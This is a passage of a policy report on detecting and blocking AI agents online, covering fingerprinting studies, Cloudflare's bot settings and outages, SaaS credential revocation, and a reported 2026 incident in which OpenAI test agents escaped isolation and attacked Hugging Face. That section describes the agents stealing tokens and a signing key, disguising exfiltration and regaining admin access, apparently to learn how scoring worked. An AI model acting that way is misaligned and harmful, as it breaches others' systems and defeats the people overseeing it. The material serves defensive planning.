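Kang and colleagues built a site with seven test pages and ran six agents on it 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared these with 30 human volunteers and three traditional crawlers. Their classifier separated the agents from the humans perfectly once it could use the visitors' behaviour. The Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents had nearly identical connections and headers, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's Gemini agent from either of those alone. It distinguished these three agents much better by the timing of their requests,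 with an F1 score of at least 0.90 for each.

The classifier could tell AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern apart even though all three ran the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. It was therefore recognising the agent software, which shows the model a page and turns its answers into clicks. An agent might keep much the same fingerprint if its operator replaced the model.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, did the reverse, keeping the agent software fixed and changing the model. Fourteen models, including open-weight ones from the Qwen and Gemma families, worked through 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script recorded the sequence and timing of their clicks, scrolls and keystrokes, and a classifier used only this record to identify the model. Random guessing among 14 models would be right about 7% of the time. The easiest model to recognise, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite,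 reached an F1 of 0.96 on one of the four task sets, and the hardest scored 0.45 on another. The average across all four was about 0.75.

The best clue was how long a model waited before acting and how much that wait varied. This is consistent with the finding that browser-control software makes agents look different from people. The model's timing then helps distinguish between agents that use the same software.

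A site can identify the model behind an agent only under fairly narrow conditions. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the classifier on agents using one piece of software and tested it on agents using another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both brought its F1 score back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site would therefore need examples of the suspect model running in each common kind of agent software, and anyone can write new agent software.

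Unknown models are even harder to identify. The researchers left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier could detect that it was unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most results were above 0.6, which is useful as a hint but far too weak to justify blocking anyone. Seed-2.0-Lite was easy to recognise when it was in the training data, but when it was left out it scored below 0.5 on three of the four task sets, so the classifier tended to misidentify it as a model from the training data.

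Detection can also be too slow. The average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded actions, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, and an agent with a short task may leave before that many are recorded. Kang and colleagues exceeded 0.6 after three requests, but their task was easier because their categories differed in connections and headers as well as behaviour.

Even when these methods work perfectly, they cannot single out the agent causing trouble, because they give the same label to every agent running the same model in the same software. Malicious websites can also use them against agents, which is what mainly worries Lugoloobi and colleagues. A site that recognises a visiting agent's model can choose the hidden instructions most likely to hijack it.

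### How well the results would hold on real websites

All of these experiments were run under conditions that favoured the detector. Two teams built their own sites with a handful of pages, and a third used one site with three tasks. Wang and colleagues checked how much this mattered by training a detector on two of their tasks and testing it on the third. With behaviour alone, the F1 score fell from above 0.99 to 0.63 when flight booking was the unfamiliar task. Adding browser traits kept it above 0.93, but those traits partly reflect the researchers' own test computers, so they might help less with agents on other people's machines.

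The classifiers also had a fixed list of possible labels. On a real site, they would give an agent that isn't on the list the label it matched most closely, which might be "human".

The human samples are a bigger problem. The students in FP-Agent used their own computers while the local agents ran on the researchers' machines, so people and agents may look more different than they are in practice. Kang and colleagues had all 30 volunteers use one laptop to protect their privacy, so the human data partly reflected that laptop's traits. When they repeated the analysis without the traits most likely to reveal the source, the combined score was still perfect. Fayolle and colleagues' comparison was better in one respect, because their human visits came from the same two Linux machines as the local agents. But there were only 40 such visits, all by the researchers, and each test of the classifier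 would have included about eight.

Samples this small can't show that a detector is safe to use on the public. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of people would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of 30 human sessions. Wang and colleagues kept a fifth of their data for testing, which would include about 109 of their 546 human sessions. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people would have a one in three chance of flagging none of those. A busy shop has so many visitors that the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% error rate would affect a large number of people.

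It is also unclear how long these fingerprints will keep working. Most of the agents ran with default settings, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign that theirs were trying to avoid detection. Some tools advertise a stealth mode, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes often made the agent easier to detect, because the altered traits were no longer consistent with each other. This shows only that current disguises are poor. Kang and colleagues left the study of determined opponents who imitate human behaviour for future work. They expect that imitating every kind of evidence at once would be costly, which is plausible, but they haven't measured the cost.

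Lugoloobi and colleagues tested two other countermeasures. When they added random delays to the agents' actions, a classifier that had not been trained on such delays became much worse at identifying the model, but it largely recovered after retraining on delayed visits. The results were similar when they told every model to follow a fixed browsing procedure. So a site can catch up with a change if it notices the change and can collect new examples, which is far easier for a large bot-detection company than for a single shop.

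The challenge results also depend on the agents' own refusals. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts because of its safety guidelines, and Fayolle and colleagues counted these as blocks even though the CAPTCHA itself did not defeat the agent. A site can't count on the same refusals from an open-weight model, because its operator can retrain it. The Claude models in these tests date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at puzzles.

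Waiting for more evidence improves accuracy but gives the agent time to act. In FP-Agent, accuracy levelled off after about one minute when detection used both browser traits and behaviour, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a shop that relied on behaviour alone might not be sure that a visitor was an agent until the order was going through. The shop could check the evidence again before it accepts payment or ships the goods, instead of deciding only when the visitor arrives.

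### The people a detector blocks by mistake

Suppose a shop has 1,000,000 sessions in a month, and 1% of them are agents. Its detector flags 95% of agent sessions and wrongly flags 1% of human sessions, and the shop blocks every flagged session. The shop then blocks 9,500 of the 10,000 agent sessions and 9,900 of the 990,000 human sessions. Slightly more than half of the blocked sessions are human, even though the detector correctly classifies 99% of human sessions.

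This happens because there are so many more humans than agents to be wrong about. If p is the share of sessions that are agents, d the share of agents the detector catches and f the share of humans it wrongly flags, then:

human share of blocked sessions = f × (1 − p) ÷ [f × (1 − p) + d × p]

The table applies the formula to some other assumptions, still with a million sessions. None of the rates comes from a real shop.

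| Agents' share of sessions | Agents caught | Humans wrongly flagged | Agent sessions blocked | Human sessions blocked | Human share of blocked sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 51% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |
| 1% | 99% | 5% | 9,900 | 49,500 | 83% |
| 10% | 95% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 91% |

The true share of agents varies between sites and is hard to measure, since counting them requires the same imperfect detectors. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots made up 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025, but that includes crawlers, which can fetch thousands of pages without behaving like customers. If agents become more common, a detector with the same error rates will block fewer humans for each agent it catches.

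A detector usually produces a score, and the site chooses the threshold above which it blocks. In an emergency, such as a wave of agents placing orders with stolen cards, a shop may want to lower the threshold. In the example in the third row of the table, the shop catches 400 more agent sessions than in the first row but also blocks 39,600 more human sessions, or 99 for each extra agent session. That could be worthwhile if each of those agents might empty somebody's bank account and each person loses only a few minutes, but it would be a terrible trade for a pharmacy.

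The results get worse if the emergency concerns one particular agent. Suppose that agent accounts for 100 of the million sessions, and the shop has a fingerprint that, as before, catches 95% of the agent's sessions and wrongly flags 1% of all others. The shop would catch 95 of the 100 sessions and flag 9,999 innocent ones. It would therefore be unwise to close an account or report someone to the police because of a fingerprint match alone. A match is better used as a reason to look again. A shop could also keep its normal threshold for people who are browsing and apply the lower one only to large orders or new accounts. It could hold a suspicious order until the customer confirms it, instead of refusing it. A shop would do best to settle these thresholds before an emergency, when it has time to test them on past traffic and see how many customers they would have turned away.

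Detectors almost certainly mistake some people for agents more often than others, although the calculation so far has treated these mistakes as random. Signs of an agent include text that appears all at once, very regular keystrokes and a pointer that doesn't travel across the screen. Some disabled people use dictation software, screen readers or switch controls, which can produce similar patterns. People who navigate by keyboard may not move a pointer at all. None of the studies set out to test such users, so the results don't show how often a detector would mistake one for an agent.

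An acceptable average can hide a very bad result for people who use assistive software. Suppose 1% of the shop's human sessions involve such software, and the detector wrongly flags half of those sessions but only 0.5% of other human sessions. It flags 4,950 sessions from users of assistive software and about 4,900 from everyone else. The overall rate is still just under 1%, so the shop's reports would look the same as before.

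These mistakes can also repeat. Someone flagged because of a passing network problem can probably get in by trying again later, but someone flagged because of how they type will have the same trouble tomorrow, and perhaps at every other site that uses the same detector. A CAPTCHA is not a reliable remedy, since a blind customer can't solve a visual puzzle, and Fayolle and colleagues warn that combining several challenges may make a site much harder for legitimate visitors to use. At the least, a site should offer a route that doesn't depend on the same evidence, such as a code sent to the customer's phone or a member of staff who can lift the block.

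More accurate detection would help people whom a site mistakes for agents, but it wouldn't help a disabled person who uses an agent, perhaps because a shop's website is too hard to operate without one. Even if the shop correctly detects the agent, a ban on all agents leaves that customer unable to buy anything. The shop would have to make an exception, for instance by admitting agents that sign their requests, or give the customer another way to order.

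## Cloudflare's default blocking as a case of network-wide refusal

Cloudflare's reverse proxy handles traffic for more than a fifth of all websites, so one change there can affect a very large number of shops, newspapers and forums on the same day, whereas a shop that blocks agents affects only its own visitors. Between 2024 and 2026, Cloudflare changed its settings for AI traffic several times, at first for crawlers and later for agents too. These changes are the main example so far of one company changing AI access across many sites, though they were less sweeping than the headlines about them.

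### Blocking crawlers in 2024 and 2025

Cloudflare began by offering its customers a one-click button to block AI crawlers. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* dates the button to July 2024, while Cloudflare (2025) gives September 2024. Site owners had to opt in, but by July 2025 more than a million customers had done so.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers by default. In practice, it required anyone adding a new domain to choose at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers, and they could change that choice at any time. Existing sites kept their settings, so the new default could spread only as fast as new sites joined.

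Cloudflare presented default blocking as a commercial measure. It argued that AI companies were taking publishers' work without sending readers back, and it launched the change with support from Condé Nast, the Associated Press, Reddit and dozens of others. It also opened a marketplace, Pay Per Crawl, where sites could charge crawlers for access.

A block meant to get AI companies to negotiate can still work even if many crawlers get through, as long as the biggest companies respect it. But blocking agents to prevent fraud has to work against operators who have no intention of negotiating.

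### Blocking agents in 2026

On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare replaced the single button with three controls, which are also available on its free plan. Lee and Becker define the three classes of traffic in *Your site, your rules*. Search bots index a site to answer questions about it later. Training bots collect content to train or fine-tune a model. Agents act on a person's behalf, usually in real time. They include ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for someone in a chat, and Claude or Gemini operating a Chrome browser. A site owner can allow each class, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare singled out those pages because an ad suggests that the owner wants a person to see it.

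Cloudflare also announced that from 15 September, new domains would block Training and Agent bots by default on pages with ads. According to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, free accounts would switch to the same defaults unless they opted out in time. Crawlers with several purposes would have to follow the strictest rule that applied to them. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot crawl for both search and training, so every site that blocked training would have blocked them too. A newspaper that had pressed the button in 2024 to keep its articles out of AI models would have risked disappearing from Google Search.

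Cloudflare dropped much of this plan before the deadline. Lee's post *Say it once*, which PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* dates to 21 August, listed what an operator had to do to keep a mixed-use crawler from being refused: respect a "no training" preference in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show owners which of their pages it had made available for training, and show publicly that opting out would not hurt a site's search results. On 15 September Cloudflare labelled Apple, Google and Microsoft "Accountable", meaning they had met these conditions or given dates for meeting them.

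The table compares the July plan with what Cloudflare introduced.

| Sites affected | Plan of July 2026 | Introduced on 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New sites with ads | Allow Search; block Training and Agent on pages with ads | Recommended setting: allow Search, disallow Training, block Agent on pages with ads |
| New sites without ads | The same default, with no ad pages for it to act on | Recommended setting: allow all three |
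| Free customers who had chosen nothing | Move to the new defaults | No move announced |
| Sites using the old one-click block | Also refuse Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Admit those three for search; block Agent on pages with ads |

"Disallow" is weaker than "block" because it puts a request not to train in robots.txt and lets the Accountable mixed-use crawlers keep crawling for search, while Cloudflare still blocks other training crawlers. Some of the conditions also rested on promises. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* reports that Microsoft was aiming to support the robots.txt request in early 2027. Until then, the new setting sends Bing no such request.

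It is doubtful whether free customers who had done nothing were moved. Gulf News' *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, published on the day of the deadline, said they would be, but it repeated other parts of the July plan that Cloudflare had already abandoned. Cloudflare's announcement doesn't mention these customers, and Search Engine Journal describes only the migration of sites that had already chosen some kind of block.

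The last row of the table is better evidence that one company can change access to sites without each owner acting. The owners of those sites had asked Cloudflare to block crawlers that collect training data. From September, Cloudflare would also block agents on those sites' pages with ads, and it told most customers that they didn't need to change anything. Owners who disagreed could switch off the agent block, but they would have to notice it first.

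Cloudflare's treatment of Google suggests a limit to this power. Cloudflare can claim some success, since the three companies made new commitments about what they would show site owners, but Google had offered its opt-out from training, Google-Extended, before Cloudflare announced the July plan. Cloudflare also had good reason not to carry out its threat. On its network, 17% of sites restrict AI training but fewer than 1% block search crawlers, so blocking Googlebot on every site that restricts training would have harmed many customers who wanted it to visit. The same problem would arise in an emergency if the dangerous agent also brought shops a large share of their orders.

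### How a setting becomes a refusal

Suppose the agent on the rented server wants to read a hard drive review in an online magazine that carries ads. Cloudflare would refuse the agent as follows.

1. Cloudflare assigns the visitor to a class. Its BotBase directory records one or more purposes for every bot it knows. According to Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots*, blocking a class stops the verified bots in it and some unverified ones that Cloudflare also assigns to it.
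2. The magazine has a setting for each class. If the owner never chose one, the default applies.
3. Cloudflare copies the magazine's settings, and its own data for recognising bots, to servers in data centres around the world.
4. The agent's request arrives at one of these data centres. A server there checks the visitor's class, the magazine's setting and whether the page carries ads, which Cloudflare detects automatically. It then returns an error instead of passing the request on, so the magazine's own server never receives it.

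Cloudflare can widen a refusal by changing either the default or the classification. A new default affects only owners who have not made a choice, while a new classification affects every site that blocks the class, even if its owner chose the settings carefully. The July plan for Googlebot would have changed the classification, leaving owners' settings at "block training" but changing which crawlers that setting covered. An emergency measure could do the same by adding a dangerous agent to a class that many sites already refuse.

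The September settings would do very little to stop the agent from buying its hard drive. Cloudflare recommends that shops without ads allow all three classes. BotBase puts checkouts on behalf of users in a separate class, Transact, which is not among the three controls that every customer gets. If the agent calls itself Chrome, Cloudflare has to recognise it before any of these settings apply, and Cloudflare's free tools failed to recognise most of the agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

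According to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages*, site owners can use a directive to opt out of AI training, but they have no equivalent for agents and can only block them. An agent built to respect site owners' wishes therefore can't check them in advance and stay away.

### How much of the web this covers

W3Techs, which surveys the technologies that websites use, found that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare in May 2026, according to Fayolle and colleagues. This is consistent with Cloudflare's own claim of "more than 20% of web domains". The W3Techs figure is a share of sites rather than visits, so a small blog counts as much as a national newspaper.

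Far fewer websites have these settings on than use Cloudflare. If 17% of Cloudflare's sites restrict AI training, those sites make up just under 4% of all websites (0.17 × 22.7%), assuming both figures count sites in a similar way. Cloudflare has not said what share of its sites block agents.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told Wired in December 2025 that the company had blocked 416 billion requests from AI bots since 1 July. That is around 2.7 billion a day, on a network that handles trillions. The total includes requests to sites that had chosen to block AI bots before blocking became the default, so it doesn't show how much the default added. It also counts requests rather than bots, and a single crawler can send millions.

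The blocks don't seem to have reduced attempts to crawl sites for AI training. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that 52% of crawler requests were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. These figures are shares of requests and may include ones that Cloudflare refused, so training crawlers could be retrieving fewer pages even if they are requesting more.

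### The outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare took eleven weeks to bring in its 2026 defaults, but it spent that time notifying customers and talking with crawler operators. An accident that Cloudflare detailed in its report *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* better shows how fast its network can change.

Cloudflare's bot-detection system uses machine learning to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the traits of a request that the system considers. To keep up with new kinds of bot, Cloudflare generates a new version of this file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network.

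That morning, a change to a database's permissions caused the file to list many traits twice. The proxy software could accept up to 200 traits and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software failed. Visitors to many websites saw an error page, although nothing was wrong with the sites themselves.

Cloudflare made the database change at 11:05 UTC, and visitors were getting errors by 11:28 at the latest. A bot-detection file can therefore reach the network and affect customers' sites within minutes, as an emergency block would need to, without the site owners doing anything.

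The accident in effect blocked everybody from some sites, so it is also evidence of the harm an emergency block could do. Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which didn't crash but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Low scores normally indicate a bot, so sites with rules against bots refused large numbers of people.

The network took far longer to recover than it had taken to fail. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected a huge attack. The database produced both good and bad files for a while, so the network kept recovering and failing again, which a faulty file would not usually cause. The company's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, also happened to go down. The engineers took about two hours to focus on the file and almost another hour to replace it. Most traffic was back to normal by 14:30, and all services by 17:06. During the outage, most customers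 who were not already logged in couldn't reach their control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on Cloudflare's own test for human visitors.

A second outage, on 5 December 2025, resembles an emergency block even more closely, because Cloudflare was rushing a protective change out to its whole network, as it would if it had to stop a dangerous agent. Researchers had just disclosed a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and Cloudflare was adjusting its firewall to protect customers from it. One of the changes went out through a system that reaches every server within seconds, without a trial on a small group first. It triggered an old bug, and about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for around 25 minutes. Cloudflare later promised to roll out such changes gradually.

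### What an emergency switch would need

Suppose thousands of copies of one agent are placing orders with stolen cards at shops across the web. Cloudflare already has most of the tools it would need to refuse them. It would mostly still need to decide how to use those tools, and it would be much better to do so in advance.

Somebody has to decide whether the danger justifies a network-wide block. Cloudflare can see an agent doing the same thing at a thousand shops, which no single shop can. It is also getting better at noticing bad behaviour. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, October 2026) announced constant checks on whether verified bots respect robots.txt and slow down when a site tells them to. But the operator of a fraudulent agent is unlikely to apply for verification, and a fraudulent order can look like any other until the cardholder complains. Whoever decides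 would therefore have to accept reports from banks, shops and the police. Since Cloudflare's engineers mistook their own faulty file for an attack, it would be sensible to require a second opinion from outside the company before starting a block. A government might also want to start one, if the law allows it to.

Cloudflare could quickly block the whole Agent class, but that would turn away every harmless agent it can recognise. For agents it knows, Cloudflare has more precise tools. Large customers can write a rule for one bot in BotBase, and Cloudflare has added separate settings for the most popular personal agents. An agent that hides its identity isn't listed in these tools, so Cloudflare would have to rely on a fingerprint to block it. If Cloudflare's sites received a billion human visits during the block, and the fingerprint wrongly matched 0.1% of them, Cloudflare would refuse a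 million visits, and the same people could be turned away from every site behind Cloudflare.

Most sites don't block agents, so a switch that respected owners' settings would leave those sites open to the fraud. Overriding the settings would break with what Cloudflare has told its customers about AI traffic, since Lee and Becker call customer choice "paramount". It would be less of a break with Cloudflare's security work. The company protected all its customers against the React flaw, including those on the free plan, without asking each of them first. Owners rarely object to that because nobody wants to be hacked, but some do want agents as customers. A reasonable compromise would be to write the override into the contract, apply it to all customers at once, and let owners opt out after reading a warning.

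More than half of internet traffic is now non-human, by Cloudflare's count, and a lot of it is useful, so a default block would need exemptions. BotBase has classes for programs that check whether a site is working, test its security, or fetch podcasts and news feeds, and servers download security updates automatically. A crude block on automation could stop all of this and leave sites less safe than before. Some websites need an exemption too. A hospital's booking system or a benefits office should probably stay open to visitors who might be agents, because wrongly refusing a patient does more harm than admitting an agent. Cloudflare would need to list the exempt programs and websites beforehand and keep both lists short, because an agent's operator will look for whatever remains open.

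The block should end at a fixed time unless somebody renews it, so that a forgotten rule doesn't keep refusing people for months. Cloudflare should save every owner's earlier settings, because returning everyone to a default would erase their choices. It also needs to be able to withdraw the rule, and customers need to be able to log in, even when the bot-detection system has failed. People and operators blocked by mistake need somewhere to complain that isn't behind the same block.

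Cloudflare would also have to decide how fast to act. It could try the rule on 1% of its servers for five minutes, then on 10% for another five, before applying it everywhere. The trial would delay the block by ten minutes and might well catch the kind of mistake that caused both outages. In the incidents that Transformer examined, noticing the problem took days at least, so a ten-minute delay would matter little in most emergencies.

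### What other companies could add

If Cloudflare blocked an agent across its network, more than three-quarters of websites would be unaffected, and the agent could move to those. Akamai and Fastly also run reverse proxies, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer them to their cloud customers.

These companies would add few sites. In 2025, W3Techs found Cloudflare on roughly four-fifths of the websites whose reverse proxy it could identify. If that was still true in May 2026, adding all the other proxy companies would raise coverage from 22.7% of websites to about 28%. Most of the remaining websites have no reverse proxy that W3Techs can identify, so each site or its hosting company would have to block the agent.

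But the sites Akamai and Fastly would add are important. Akamai's customers include many large banks, airlines and retailers, and Fastly's include big publishers and online shops. An agent that commits fraud has more use for these than for a million small blogs. Akamai and Fastly would find it harder to block agents by changing a default, because large customers tend to choose their own bot rules and have staff to manage them. The two companies could probably do more by sending those staff a tested rule and a clear warning.

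Amazon, Google and Microsoft protect sites that agents visit, but they also rent out the servers on which some agents run, so they could suspend an agent's machine, which a proxy company can't do. When Cloudflare refuses a request from a rented server, it knows the internet address and the time. The cloud company can look up which customer was using that address and suspend the machine, which also protects sites with no proxy. This wouldn't help with agents on home computers or at a hosting company that ignores complaints. The big cloud companies are also limited in how many sites they can protect, because sites that rent their servers don't have to use their firewalls.

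To respond jointly, Cloudflare, Amazon and Vercel would need a shared list of agents to refuse. That is easy for agents that sign their requests, since all three companies can check the same key and could refuse it. For agents that don't sign, the companies would have to exchange addresses and fingerprints, and compute the fingerprints in the same way. They are also competitors, so they would need legal advice before agreeing to refuse another company's product.

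Relying on several companies would reduce the damage from a mistake at one of them, but only if they don't all apply the same faulty rule at once. Any of them could make such a mistake. In June 2021, a single Fastly customer made a valid settings change that triggered a hidden bug, and 85% of Fastly's network began returning errors. Each company should therefore test a shared rule on its own traffic before switching it on, even if some then start refusing the agent later than others.

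## How SaaS platforms cut off an agent's accounts and API access

An agent can do very little on a SaaS platform ("software as a service" that customers use over the internet, such as Slack or a code-hosting site) without a credential, meaning a password, a key or an access token. The platform can cut the agent off by cancelling that credential. This is easier than keeping agents off a shop's public pages, because the platform doesn't have to work out which users are agents. If an account sends out fraudulent invoices, the platform can close it whether a person or a program is behind it.

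A credential shows which account is acting, but not who is using it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of the tokens they used belonged to ordinary users of the site. Cancelling a stolen token stops the agent, but also any of the owner's programs that use it.

### Five ways to cut an agent off

A platform can start by refusing to open an account. It might ask for a phone number, a payment card or a confirmed email address, which is one reason an agent's mailbox matters. These checks also exclude people who don't have what the platform asks for, and people its bot detector flags by mistake. An operator with one agent can easily sign up personally and give the agent the password, but doing this for a thousand agents would be very tedious, so the checks work better against large numbers of agents.

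The platform can also limit how many requests an agent makes in a given time. If the limit applies to the whole account, the agent uses up the allowance of its owner's other software, and if it applies to an internet address, the agent may slow down everyone in the same office. Rate limits hinder bulk copying, but they don't stop a fraudulent payment that needs only one request. They also work poorly against groups of agents with separate accounts. If 700 agents each stay within a limit of 60 requests an hour, they can still make 42,000 requests an hour between them.

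Cancelling a single token is the narrowest measure. Suppose the operator of the small software business has given the agent its own token for the code host. If the platform cancels it, the operator can still log in, and programs with other tokens keep running. But any other software that uses the agent's token stops working too. OpenAI had this problem in its own research systems, where many workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, a store of software packages, so cancelling that credential could not cut off just one agent.

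Cancelling an access token doesn't always cut off the agent immediately. Some platforms look up the token in a central record at every request, so a cancelled token fails the next time the agent uses it. Others issue signed tokens with an expiry time, which each server can check by itself. This is faster, but servers will accept a cancelled token until it expires unless the platform also sends them a list of cancelled tokens. If a token lasts an hour and the platform cancels it after ten minutes, the agent may keep its access for another 50 minutes. Many platforms also issue a second, longer-lasting token, which software exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires, so the platform has to cancel both.

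Revoking credentials protects only the parts of a system that require them. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials for Artifactory, a package store, on 5 July 2026, after the agents had taken it over and overloaded it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that by 8 July agents were exchanging messages there again through an access point that required no login.

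A platform can also disable an integration, an outside program that customers connect to their accounts. Each customer gives the integration a separate token, but the platform registers the integration only once, so one change can disable it for every customer. This makes sense if the integration's maker has lost control of it, because the platform doesn't have to find out which customers are at risk. But it is far too broad if only one customer is misbehaving. If 10,000 companies use the same agent to sort support requests and one uses it for fraud, disabling the integration forces the other 9,999 to sort by hand. Disabling an integration also doesn't stop an agent that clicks through the website like a person.

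Suspending the account stops everything the agent does through it, including anything it does with tokens nobody has identified as the agent's. It also locks out the account's owner and colleagues, and may harm their customers. If the code host suspends the small software business, people who rely on its software may not get the next security fix. The platform should freeze the account rather than delete it, so that the platform can reverse a mistaken suspension and investigators can see the records.

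If the platform knows which token the agent uses, it should usually cancel that token first. Otherwise, it would be safer to suspend the whole account and restore access piece by piece, because the agent could switch between tokens while the platform cancels them one at a time.

### Restricting agents by contract and interface

Platforms can also limit agents in advance, through the terms that customers accept and through the API (application programming interface), which other software uses to connect to the platform. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, introduced API terms that banned bulk export of Slack data and the use of that data to train large language models. It also reduced how fast new commercial apps from outside its own marketplace could read conversations, to one request a minute for up to 15 messages.

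At that rate an app can read 21,600 messages a day, so reading a million would take 46 days. That might be enough for an agent that answers occasional questions in one channel, but not for one that has to read a company's whole message history before searching it.

Slack presented the change as protection for customers' data, and the security argument is real. An outside company that stores thousands of businesses' messages is an attractive target, and one break-in could expose them all. But Slack's owner, Salesforce, also sells AI products that work with Slack data, so the limits hold back its competitors. Slack also exempted apps that customers had built for their own use, so someone who stole a token for one of those apps could still read messages at the old speed. The limits look better suited to controlling other vendors than to stopping a rogue agent.

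eBay relied on contract. Its user agreement of February 2026 bans "buy-for-me agents" and other software that places orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. The ban could prevent mistaken purchases and the disputes that follow them. It also protects eBay's business, since an agent doesn't look at advertisements or browse, and the exception for permitted agents lets eBay choose which AI companies may send it customers.

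A clause like this doesn't stop an order. eBay still has to recognise that an agent is placing it, and then it can suspend the account, which belongs to a human buyer. The clause mostly deters companies that have a name to protect and can't afford to have their customers banned. (Whether a court would enforce it is a separate question.)

One way to tell whether a platform banned an agent for security or commercial reasons is to ask what the agent's maker could do to regain access. When Amazon cut off Meta's Muse in September 2026, one of its complaints was that the agent didn't identify itself. If Amazon readmitted Muse once the agent signed its requests and behaved well, that would suggest that security was an important reason for the ban. If Amazon kept refusing Muse while allowing its own shopping agent, the reason would be mainly commercial. This matters because a platform can drop a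 commercial ban as part of a business deal, even if the agent is no safer than before.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It meant to isolate the agents, but they got onto the internet and found ways to communicate with each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked.

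Agents had been using Hugging Face without permission since the spring, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 13 May an agent in a training run searched the site with a user's token that had leaked online. On 26 May other agents found six such tokens, used them to create a repository, and hosted a small program on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack. The tokens were genuine, so checking them alone would not have shown that someone other than their owners was using them.

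The table lists the events of the July attack from Hugging Face's side, with times in UTC. It combines the reports by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises a longer report by Hugging Face.

| Date | What the agents or OpenAI did | What Hugging Face noticed or did |
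|---|---|---|
| 10 July | One agent found 14 working user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Others tried to open accounts and asked for access to restricted datasets. | It rejected some agents as bots because they came from an OpenAI server. A few agents got access to datasets. |
| 11–12 July | Agents entered internal systems and took credentials. Most of them stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. | Security tools raised alerts, but nobody connected them in time. |
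| 13 July | The remaining agents copied source code. Their last recorded action was at 14:14. | It cut off their network access, revoked keys and asked the cloud company Modal to shut them out of a machine there. |
| 16 July | – | It disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attack had affected its data. | – |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had taken, and got in touch. | It replied that it had already replaced two of them, and that an OpenAI server name had turned up in its own investigation. |

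The bot check of 10 July required only an internet address, and it didn't stop the agents. They had already taken over a program someone was running on Modal and could reach Hugging Face from there without showing OpenAI's address.

Hugging Face could not lock the agents out properly until it realised that somebody was inside its internal systems. The agents were reading internal credentials by 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, nearly two and a half days before their last recorded action. Hugging Face says an AI system that sorts its security alerts spotted the break-in. According to noze, several tools had raised alerts, but these were not given the priority they deserved, so they did not provide a clear picture of the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed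 its response.

Hugging Face also had to work out which credentials to cancel. It had records of more than 17,000 actions, and the agents had disguised much of what they sent out. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, so cancelling just those would have left the rest working. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days.

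Hugging Face also began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Replacing them interrupts more legitimate programs, but it works even if the list of stolen credentials is incomplete. The company also closed the flaws in its dataset processing that had let the agents in, and rebuilt the affected machines. Otherwise the agents could have come back and taken the new credentials.

noze reports that the agents also obtained a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign tokens, and then issued themselves valid new ones. Cancelling tokens one by one doesn't help when agents can issue more, so the platform has to replace the signing key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it. OpenAI had the same problem with its own package store. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left there, and used it to regain administrator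 access.

The attack was already much weaker when Hugging Face locked the agents out. All eleven of the agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the most important coordinators were gone by early on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed them, so the lockout didn't cause most of the decline. But the remaining agents were still busy, and about 5,000 of the 17,600 actions in noze's daily counts took place on 12 and 13 July.

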